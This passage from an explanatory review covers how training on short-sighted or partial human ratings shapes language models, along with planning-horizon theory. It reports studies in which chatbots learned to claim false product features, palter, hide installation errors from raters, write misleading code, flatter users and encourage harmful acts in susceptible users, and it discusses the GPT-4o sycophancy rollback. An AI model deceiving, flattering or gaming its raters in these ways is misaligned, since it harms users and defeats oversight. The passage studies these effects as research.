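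This theory assumes that the labels reflect the true reward, with at most some random noise. If the raters are short-sighted, the "true reward" in the formula is the short-sighted one. Collecting more comparisons then makes it possible to train harder without losing the raters' approval, and harder training moves the policy further towards what short-sighted raters like.

### An experiment with a length bias

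A study of mathematical reasoning shows unusually clearly how a policy drifts along with a known bias in its score. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a critic, a network that had learned to predict whether an attempt at a problem would turn out to be correct. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model with the critic's prediction as the only reward and no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held the policy near its starting point.

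The critic predicted correctness well but was biased against long responses. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, responses became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps. The policy had largely stopped reasoning, and its accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points.

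Li and colleagues next ran four versions that corrected the score for length by different amounts. They expressed the strength of the correction as a percentage of the typical score gap between right and wrong answers:

| Strength of correction | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
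| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The accuracy figures are for AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting model scored 21.2 per cent. The change in response length had a correlation of 0.983 with the strength of the correction. Responses shrank when short answers still scored higher and grew when the correction made long ones score higher. In the run with the strongest correction, accuracy rose above the 25.0 per cent peak of a model trained on the real answers, then collapsed. By the end, responses stated their answer 68 times on average.

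The correlation rests on only four runs. The more strongly corrected runs were also longer, with lengths rising from 87 to 257 steps, so they had more time to drift. The change of direction is stronger evidence, because run length alone wouldn't explain why some responses shrank and others grew.

A yes/no reward largely stopped the drift. The researchers corrected the score for length, then gave a reward of 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 if it didn't. Response length stayed within 13 per cent of its starting value for more than 300 steps. This is consistent with the exponential weight, because with only two possible scores no response can earn an extreme one. With the threshold but no length correction, responses still became 20 per cent shorter in 100 steps. A yes/no reward for chatbot answers would similarly limit how strongly training favours the most charming short-sighted ones, but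 training would still favour them if raters said yes to them more often.

### Correcting the score

Subtracting a known bias from the reward can lead the policy to develop a different one, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a three-billion-parameter chatbot against a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. Under the strongest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence in its answers also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

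Their explanation is that caveats take up words, so a penalty on length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. Brevity may also have hurt accuracy more directly, by leaving the model less room to work out an answer. A developer who measured only length would have counted the penalty as a success. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which many developers check, didn't change. In the 2024 study of direct methods, a correction for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

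Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. This is because the outcome depends on what the trained policy later produces, which the fixed set doesn't contain. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected score and then measuring several other features of its output, including length, confidence and sycophancy. A penalty on short-sighted advice would need the same check, since it might produce answers that mention the future often but contain no better plan.

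Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing a behaviour. It subtracts the following amount from the score of every response that shows the behaviour:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

In the 55–45 example, a penalty of λ = 0.20 exactly cancels the gap and returns the rate of A to 20 per cent. In the example with the charming answers, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but the penalty has to be about 1.08 at β = 5, so a developer who increases the pressure has to recalculate it. This penalty yields the policy closest to the uncorrected one among all those that don't increase the behaviour. It changes how often the policy gives each kind of answer, but not the mix of answers within each kind.

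The formula gives a different λ for every prompt, which would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty. They haven't tested how well their version preserves the other benefits of training, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty only stops the behaviour from increasing, so a starting model that is already short-sighted would stay that way.

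The correction depends on a reliable detector for the behaviour, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. A sycophancy detector has to recognise when an answer agrees with something the user said, and the text contains both the answer and the user's statement. But whether advice about a debt is short-sighted depends on what happens to the debt, which the text often doesn't reveal. A detector that could reliably identify short-sighted advice would need the foresight that the evaluator lacks, and a developer with such a detector could use it to score the answers instead.

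## What happens when language models are trained on immediate ratings?

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of the same customer-advice chatbots on immediate ratings and others on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The chatbots trained on immediate ratings received high ratings but led customers to make bad purchases.

### A shop with hidden product features

In the main task, a customer wants a product with one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. Some entries are blank, so the table doesn't always show whether a product has the feature. The other two tasks have the same structure but use restaurants and online courses.

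The researchers score each visit by its "true utility":

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature

If two televisions have 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two shops, decides what to buy, and picks the shop whose service it found more satisfying. For each task, 10,000 of these comparisons are used to train two much smaller chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

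In the immediate condition, the customer compares the shops based only on the conversations. With "partial hindsight", it first learns whether the product it bought has the required feature, and with "oracle hindsight" it sees all the hidden information. Liang and colleagues call training on hindsight ratings "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" (RLHS).

They trained the chatbots with two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In PPO, the policy keeps writing new responses and a reward model scores them. DPO uses only a fixed set of comparisons.

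### Satisfaction rose while purchases got worse

For Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Algorithm | Ratings used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers made one and would have been better off buying nothing.

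In one test conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution. The table listed 8K for the televisions at $1,438 and $1,860 and gave no resolution for a third at $1,010. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

PPO did more harm than DPO, producing a significantly larger gap between ratings and utility, possibly because it optimises harder, since the policy can keep finding new responses that the reward model scores highly. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for the restaurant and course advisers, as it did for the shop.

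The effects outside the shop were smaller. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise invented facts, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57 to 50 per cent after training on immediate ratings and was 58 per cent after training with hindsight. On a separate set of hallucination tests, its average fell from 44 to 43 per cent with immediate ratings and rose to 50 per cent with hindsight.

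### Error or misreporting?

The trained chatbots might have made false claims because they had lost track of the products' features, or because they had stopped reporting those features accurately. To find out which, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, set the required feature of the cheapest product to present, absent or unspecified in 1,200 shopping scenarios each. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had it:

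| Feature in the chatbot's table | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each answer to measure its beliefs. After training, its claims to customers matched these beliefs much less closely. The beliefs had not become much less accurate, so the chatbots were mostly misreporting them. These probabilities measure belief only indirectly, but the last row of the table supports the same conclusion, because in that case the chatbot's prompt contained the correct answer.

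Training also encouraged paltering, a subtler form of deception that misleads people with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. A rater who checked every sentence for accuracy could still approve such an answer. Paltering became much more common in the shop, and the loss of utility associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89 points.

The false claims were about the products, not the customer's opinions, so they weren't flattery in the usual sense. Customers cared whether the television would have 8K resolution, but they believed a false statement about it. The immediate rating was short-sighted in that it left out how the purchase would turn out, and this happened because customers predicted the outcome badly, not because they undervalued the future.

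A rater with the product table could have caught the false claim without waiting for any outcome. Liang and colleagues didn't test a condition in which the evaluator sees the table's entry for the recommended product but no outcome, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from hindsight and how much from simply telling the evaluator the truth about the product.

### The study with real customers

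Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with Llama-3-8B chatbots trained by DPO. Each person saw one of ten scenarios, and half of the participants used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Everyone could ask about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

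| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, since the difference of 0.05 is well within chance for groups of 100. A company that compared the two chatbots by these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. The ratings correlated significantly with true utility only among people who used the second chatbot, presumably because a customer who hears the truth can judge how useful the visit has been.

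This is good evidence that people's immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in outcomes, but there are two reasons to be careful about the size of the effect. First, the chatbots' replies were written in advance for ten scenarios, so the study included few conversations, although it had many participants. Second, participants earned a flat $1.10 and weren't spending their own money, whereas someone about to pay $1,010 for a television might check the manufacturer's website first.

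### Why hindsight removes the incentive to mislead

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can change that expectation. Liang and colleagues call the expected utility under the customer's own beliefs the "foresight value". The "hindsight value" is the expected utility under a separate world model that simulates what happens after the customer acts.

Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves, and the utility is 0. If it claims that the cheapest set has 8K, the customer might believe this with 90 per cent confidence and buy the set. The two ratings then reward different answers:

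| Answer | Utility the customer expects | Utility after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 0 |
| The false claim | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

Training on the first column favours the false claim, and a more convincing lie scores even higher. In the second column, a more convincing lie only makes the bad purchase more likely.

The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly reports 8K resolution 10 per cent of the time, whatever the chatbot said, the false claim scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, which is still lower than the score for telling the truth. In this example, lying scores higher only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time.

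The conversation should affect what the customer buys, but not the facts about the product that the simulator relies on. If the simulator treats the chatbot's claims as true, false claims can distort its prediction just as they misled the customer. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt when the simulator predicts the outcome.

Making the simulator independent of the policy's answers removes the reward for influencing it, but the policy can still exploit the simulator's fixed mistakes. If a simulator wrongly treats every expensive television as having 8K, training will favour recommending expensive televisions.

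Liang and colleagues also calculate how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the error in comparing two courses of events is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. At γ = 0.99 it is still 60 after 50 steps, so the guarantee helps little when the distant future matters a lot. The guarantee also assumes that the outcomes are real or correctly simulated.

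### How far do the shop results generalise?

A purchase is easy to simulate because the simulator only has to check one product against one requirement. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's own model, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when using the large simulator and −0.71 when training on immediate ratings. This is encouraging, but simulating a year of debt repayments would be harder because it would mean predicting someone's income, spending and willpower. The researchers acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

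Even in the shop, the simulated outcome used for partial hindsight showed evaluators only the product the customer bought, so their feedback would do little to discourage the chatbot from hiding a cheaper one. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said the only suitable model cost $950, although its table also listed one at $770. The customer bought the $950 model, for a utility of 0.81.

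The training ratings came from an AI judge, so the policies learned to get high ratings from a language model rather than from people. In a check on ten scenarios, the judge preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a judge that agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time would still match all ten in about 6 per cent of such checks. The judge may also have rated more generously than people would. In Liang and colleagues' follow-up, it gave top marks to more than 80 per cent of responses from policies trained on immediate ratings, whereas people in the human study gave an average of 3.74 out of 5. Human ratings might therefore have pushed the policy less strongly towards false claims.

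The chatbots were also small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model could be less likely to contradict its own product table, or better at finding claims that customers believe. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

Hindsight also works only if the evaluator recognises a bad outcome. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of thumbs-up ratings for the chatbot Claude, found that conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some people with such beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still expressed no regret. They might give another thumbs up if asked again a month later.

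### Raters who cannot see or check the work

Earlier studies found related failures that would occur even if raters cared about the distant future as much as the present. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can hide the error message if the installation fails. Suppose success is worth 1 to the rater and failure 0, and the rater thinks a log with no error message has a 10 per cent chance of concealing a failure. A log with no error message then scores 0.9 and a log that shows the error scores 0, so training favours hiding the error.

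The paper calls this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes the rater overestimate its work. It also describes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent takes wasteful steps to prove that it did well. In both cases the rater lacks information about something that has already happened, so showing the rater the full log would fix the problem without hindsight.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied mistakes that raters could in principle have found. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. People then had three minutes to check each answer and ten minutes to check each program. After training, people approved more of the output, but it was hardly more likely to be correct:

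| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model trained on stories gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The model trained on programs wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all of the evaluator's tests, even when the code was wrong.

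The time limits applied only to the people who checked the finished models, so hurried raters do not explain this result. During training, the reward for programs came from two automatic tests, and the reward model for the story task learned from people who had no time limit. Myopia does not explain the result either. The answers were already wrong when people approved them, so an evaluator who cared equally about every future year would have made the same mistake.

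The evidence for the story task is now much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all and could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible, so the policy could learn to be persuasive but not to be right.

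Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, used a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed close to chance in the original experiment. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they left text out again and kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, yet it didn't fall as the reward rose. The full story therefore explains the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or its reasoning may explain why the reward hacking disappeared.

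In reply to questions from Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack the full text. Many rating jobs do work this way, but the original paper doesn't mention the choice. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly the original experiment shows that ordinary training on paid raters' feedback has this effect.

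### Training on users' own feedback

Paid raters judge other people's conversations with a chatbot, while users judge their own, and companies can collect users' thumbs up and thumbs down for free. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that commercial incentives make the problem worse, because companies benefit when users are satisfied and keep coming back, while long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal.

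Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs up and down from simulated users. They name myopia, a liking for agreement and limited knowledge as separate reasons why users might reward harmful answers, and their four tasks can be sorted in the same way:

| Task | What the policy learned to do | Main reason for the good rating |
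|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | The user wanted approval |
| Political questions | Agree with extreme opinions | The user wanted agreement |
| Booking a trip | Claim that a failed booking had worked | The user couldn't see the error |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The user enjoyed it at first |

Only the last task closely resembles evaluator myopia. The simulated user tries something such as smoking, has a good first experience, and rates the rest of the conversation more highly, although the harm comes later. The researchers built the good experience into the simulation and call this set-up unrealistic. The task shows that a policy will exploit short-sighted ratings if it gets them, but it doesn't show that real users give such ratings.

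The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model had been safety-trained and almost never behaved this way in three of the four tasks. It also appeared in the larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. In a version of the therapy task where only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the policy learned to identify these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

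Because of this targeting, a company that looked at average satisfaction, or tested the model on typical users, would see almost nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none when 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Paid raters offer some protection, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its output.

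Two obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy task. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped making false statements about the booking and instead discouraged users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

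Williams and colleagues also trained the learner with a longer horizon, up to ten steps of conversation instead of one or two. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, but training was unstable, so they don't conclude that longer horizons are safe.

Results from a real product are less alarming, though they measure something different. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model built on Llama 3.1. The developers trained a reward model on preferences for engaging replies and optimised one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed. After launch, they compared each new version with the old one on randomly chosen users over a week. Most versions significantly increased use, and the best raised use per active user by 18.2 per cent. So preferences about single replies can predict what users will do over the following days.

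Use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent with one version, even though the reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from users. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. The developers blamed over-optimisation of the reward model, an error in predicting preferences rather than short-sightedness in the preferences themselves. They now aim to keep the share of comparisons that a new version wins below 65 per cent. But a week of heavier use doesn't show that users benefited, since a chatbot that made people dependent on it would also increase use.

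### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company training on immediate ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

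In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

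A small change in the weights of two rewards can have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Combined lead of the flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training at β = 10, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
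| 0 | −1.0 | Almost 0% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 8% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 65% |

The thumbs signal is equally biased in the last two rows. The policy changes direction because the primary reward no longer outweighs it.

The new version mostly did well in OpenAI's checks before release. It had good results on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. A test that relies on users' immediate reactions is a poor check on training that rewards the same reactions. In the human study of the simulated shop, such a test would have missed the difference that appeared in the later ratings, true utility and regret rates.

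The case is not a controlled test of myopia, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published results for a version that differed only in the thumbs signal. It called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. It also reported no later outcomes, such as whether users came to regret the advice, so there is nothing to compare the immediate ratings with.

The failure also involved flattery, which can please people for as long as they receive it. Some of the harm may well have been delayed, for instance if someone acted on an impulse that ChatGPT had encouraged. But OpenAI recognised the problem within two days, partly from user feedback, so at least some of it was visible quickly. A better explanation may be that a small test group and a simple thumbs signal poorly reflected what users wanted even at the time.

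To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train three otherwise identical models: one with the thumbs signal, one without it, and one with ratings from the same users weeks later. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure it. Delayed ratings would help when users discover that advice was bad, but a user who enjoys flattery might be just as satisfied a year later.

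## How much is lost when a policy is trained with too short a horizon?

Accurate ratings don't guarantee a far-sighted policy, because the training algorithm may discount later rewards too steeply. Depending on the task, the resulting policy can miss almost all of the reward it could have collected, or none of it. When data are scarce, a discount factor that is too low can even produce a better policy than the correct factor would.

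Suppose the evaluator rewards every step correctly, so that only the learner is short-sighted. Developers train the policy with a discount factor γ_train but care about its return at a higher discount factor, γ_true. This is a simplification because Pitis describes plausible preferences about walking along a cliff that no fixed γ can represent.

### The worst case

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, derive a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the learner knows exactly how its actions affect the environment, the loss is at most

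(γ_true − γ_train) / ((1 − γ_true)(1 − γ_train)) × R_max

A policy that earns R_max at every step has a return of R_max/(1−γ). Raising the discount factor from γ_train to γ_true therefore adds at most R_max/(1−γ_true) − R_max/(1−γ_train) to any policy's return, which equals the formula above. It can't reduce a return, because no reward is negative. The trained policy has the highest return at γ_train, so at γ_true no other policy can beat it by more than this amount.

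With γ_true = 0.99, γ_train = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit on the loss is 100 − 10 = 90 points, out of a maximum possible return of 100. A simple choice between two options can bring the loss close to this limit. The quick option gives 1 point per step for seven steps and then nothing. The slow option gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 point per step forever.

| Discount factor | Quick option | Slow option |
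|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 6.8 | 93.2 |

A learner with γ = 0.9 picks the quick option and gives up 86 points.

### Why ordinary tasks are different

A policy can lose that much only if it faces a choice that permanently cuts it off from nearly all later reward. Many tasks contain no such choice. In the earlier example of the reassurance and the repayment plan, the plan is better at every γ above about 0.80, so training at 0.9 instead of 0.99 loses no reward. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) calls this kind of threshold the Blackwell discount factor. Every task with finitely many states and actions has one, and raising γ beyond it doesn't improve the policy.

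The 90-point limit also ignores everything about the task except its largest reward. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, derived limits that use more of its structure (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task described by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards). One of these limits depends on two quantities. Let κ be the largest difference in value between any two states at γ_train, and let d be the largest amount of probability that a change of action can move from some next states to others. The loss is then at most

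d × κ × (γ_true − γ_train) / ((1 − γ_true)(1 − γ_true(1 − d)))

For the same two discount factors, this gives:

| Largest difference in value, κ | Influence of actions, d | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the maximum) | 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 9.0 |
| Any | 0 | 0 |

If actions have no effect on the next state, a learner can use γ = 0 without any loss. Lefebvre and Durand point out that this justifies treating each of a recommender system's suggestions as a separate decision if it doesn't affect how later suggestions turn out. Ordinary chatbot training similarly assumes that a response doesn't affect the next prompt, but in a real conversation it often does, so a loss of zero in the training set-up is little evidence of how much users lose.

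### Choosing the best-looking step

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often choose each step by how good it looks on its own. They prove that such a policy can lose by an arbitrarily large amount, using a task with two choices:

1. At the start, the agent can take step a or step b. Neither earns anything, but a has the higher score.
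2. After a, the only possible move ends the task with a reward of 0.
3. After b, the only possible move ends the task with a reward of M.

A policy that takes the best-scored step chooses a and earns 0, however large M is. This is consistent with the bound derived by Jiang and colleagues, which grows with the largest reward, here M.

The score in this construction differs from the true reward. A learner trained on the true rewards would choose b at any γ above zero, so the example illustrates the effect of a score that ignores the future more than the effect of a slightly low discount factor. Suppose instead that a earned 1 point immediately. A learner with γ = 0.9 would then choose a only if M were below 1.11, and would lose at most 0.1 points at γ_true = 0.99. A longer delay could make the loss much larger, up to about 116 points if M arrived after 50 steps instead of one.

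A wider search doesn't solve the problem if it ranks plans by the same scores. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial plans, discards b immediately if enough worthless steps score higher. Looking one step further ahead does solve it, but the prize can always lie just beyond the point where the agent stops looking. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps can lose at least

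R_max × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down

In a task of 100 steps, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss 24 prizes, and one that looks nine steps ahead can still miss nine.

In their experiments, agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts, which always contained a path to the answer. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link on three sets of questions, and averaged the accuracy over four language models and two agent designs:

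| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scored step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates several possible continuations, uses their results to revise its estimate of the first step, takes that step and then plans again.

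A trap is a first step that scores highly but leads away from the answer. The first two methods have high trap rates partly because a trap, by definition, ranks highly on the score these methods follow. The researchers ran a better test by choosing the first step themselves. All the methods performed about equally well after a correct first step, and all failed after a trap.

Two-step lookahead raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. This is the cleanest estimate of how much a longer horizon helps, because the method adds up the same kind of step scores over two steps. FLARE also has a language model compare whole paths, so some of its further gain may come from better evaluation.

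Wang and colleagues also tested agents on 200 simulated household tasks. An agent that chose one step at a time succeeded in 61.3 per cent of them, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 per cent. An agent that reasoned before acting and was trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 per cent, a difference of less than one task. Training can therefore provide much of the benefit of planning. But the researchers didn't vary the discount factor used in training, so these results don't show how much performance is lost when it is set too low.

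### When a lower discount factor gives a better policy

A learner usually has to estimate the effects of its actions from limited data, and a long horizon makes errors in those estimates more harmful. Jiang and colleagues add a term for these errors to their limit. The term grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ_train)² and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has observed each action in each state. Raising γ_train from 0.9 to 0.99 removes the 90-point term but makes the error term at least 100 times larger, so the limit is often lowest at a discount factor in between.

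The formula is useful for understanding this trade-off, but its values can be far too large to estimate the actual loss. For example, in a task with ten states and two actions, the error term at γ = 0.99 still exceeds 1,000 points after each action has been observed 1,000 times in each state, even though no policy can earn more than 100 points.

A planner that uses a faulty model with γ = 0.99 relies on the model's predictions for roughly the next hundred steps, and may choose a policy that looks good only because of the model's errors. Lowering γ reduces the number of policies that those errors could make look best. For a given set of rewards without ties, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, whatever the model predicts. When γ is close enough to 1, in a task with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal, depending on the model's predictions.

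Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks of that size, with γ_true = 0.99. For each task they collected between 5 and 50 runs of ten random actions, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 observations of each action in each state. They estimated a model from these data, found the best policy in the model at each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each policy did in the real task.

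The loss was highest when planning used the lowest or highest discount factors, and lowest in between. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Planning with the true discount factor therefore gave worse results than planning with an intermediate one, even when the results were judged at the true one.

However, random tasks probably favour short horizons. Each action in this experiment could lead to any of five states, so the effects of one choice faded quickly. In a task with an irreversible early choice, such a low discount factor could be disastrous. No single discount factor was best for every amount of data, but choosing one by cross-validation (planning with one part of the data and testing the policy on the rest) came close to the best result each time.

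Lowering the discount factor γ works much like regularisation, which penalises complex solutions so that a model doesn't fit the noise in its data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that for several common algorithms, a lower discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty of this kind. In the paper's experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data.

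Noisy observations can have a similar effect. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and ten agents per setting. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor worked best. With moderate noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

These experiments don't support using short-sighted evaluators. The rewards were correct, apart from random noise in some of them, and the researchers judged the policies by their long-term results.

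### Adding an estimate at the cut-off

Training with a short horizon also does no harm if the immediate score already includes the value of future rewards. If the evaluator immediately gives the repayment plan its discounted value of 1.77, even a learner with γ = 0 chooses it over the reassurance.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, combine a lower discount factor with an estimate h of how much reward can still be earned from the next state:

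new reward = r + (1 − λ) × γ × h(next state)

new discount factor = λ × γ

At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the learner considers only the next reward and the estimate. If h is exactly right, the best policy for the new task is also the best for the original one, whatever the value of λ. If h is wrong by at most ε, the loss is at most

((1 − λγ) / (1 − γ))² × ε

With an estimate accurate to within ε points, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 causes a loss of at most 100ε points. An estimate accurate to within 0.1 points would therefore reduce the worst-case loss from 90 points to 10.

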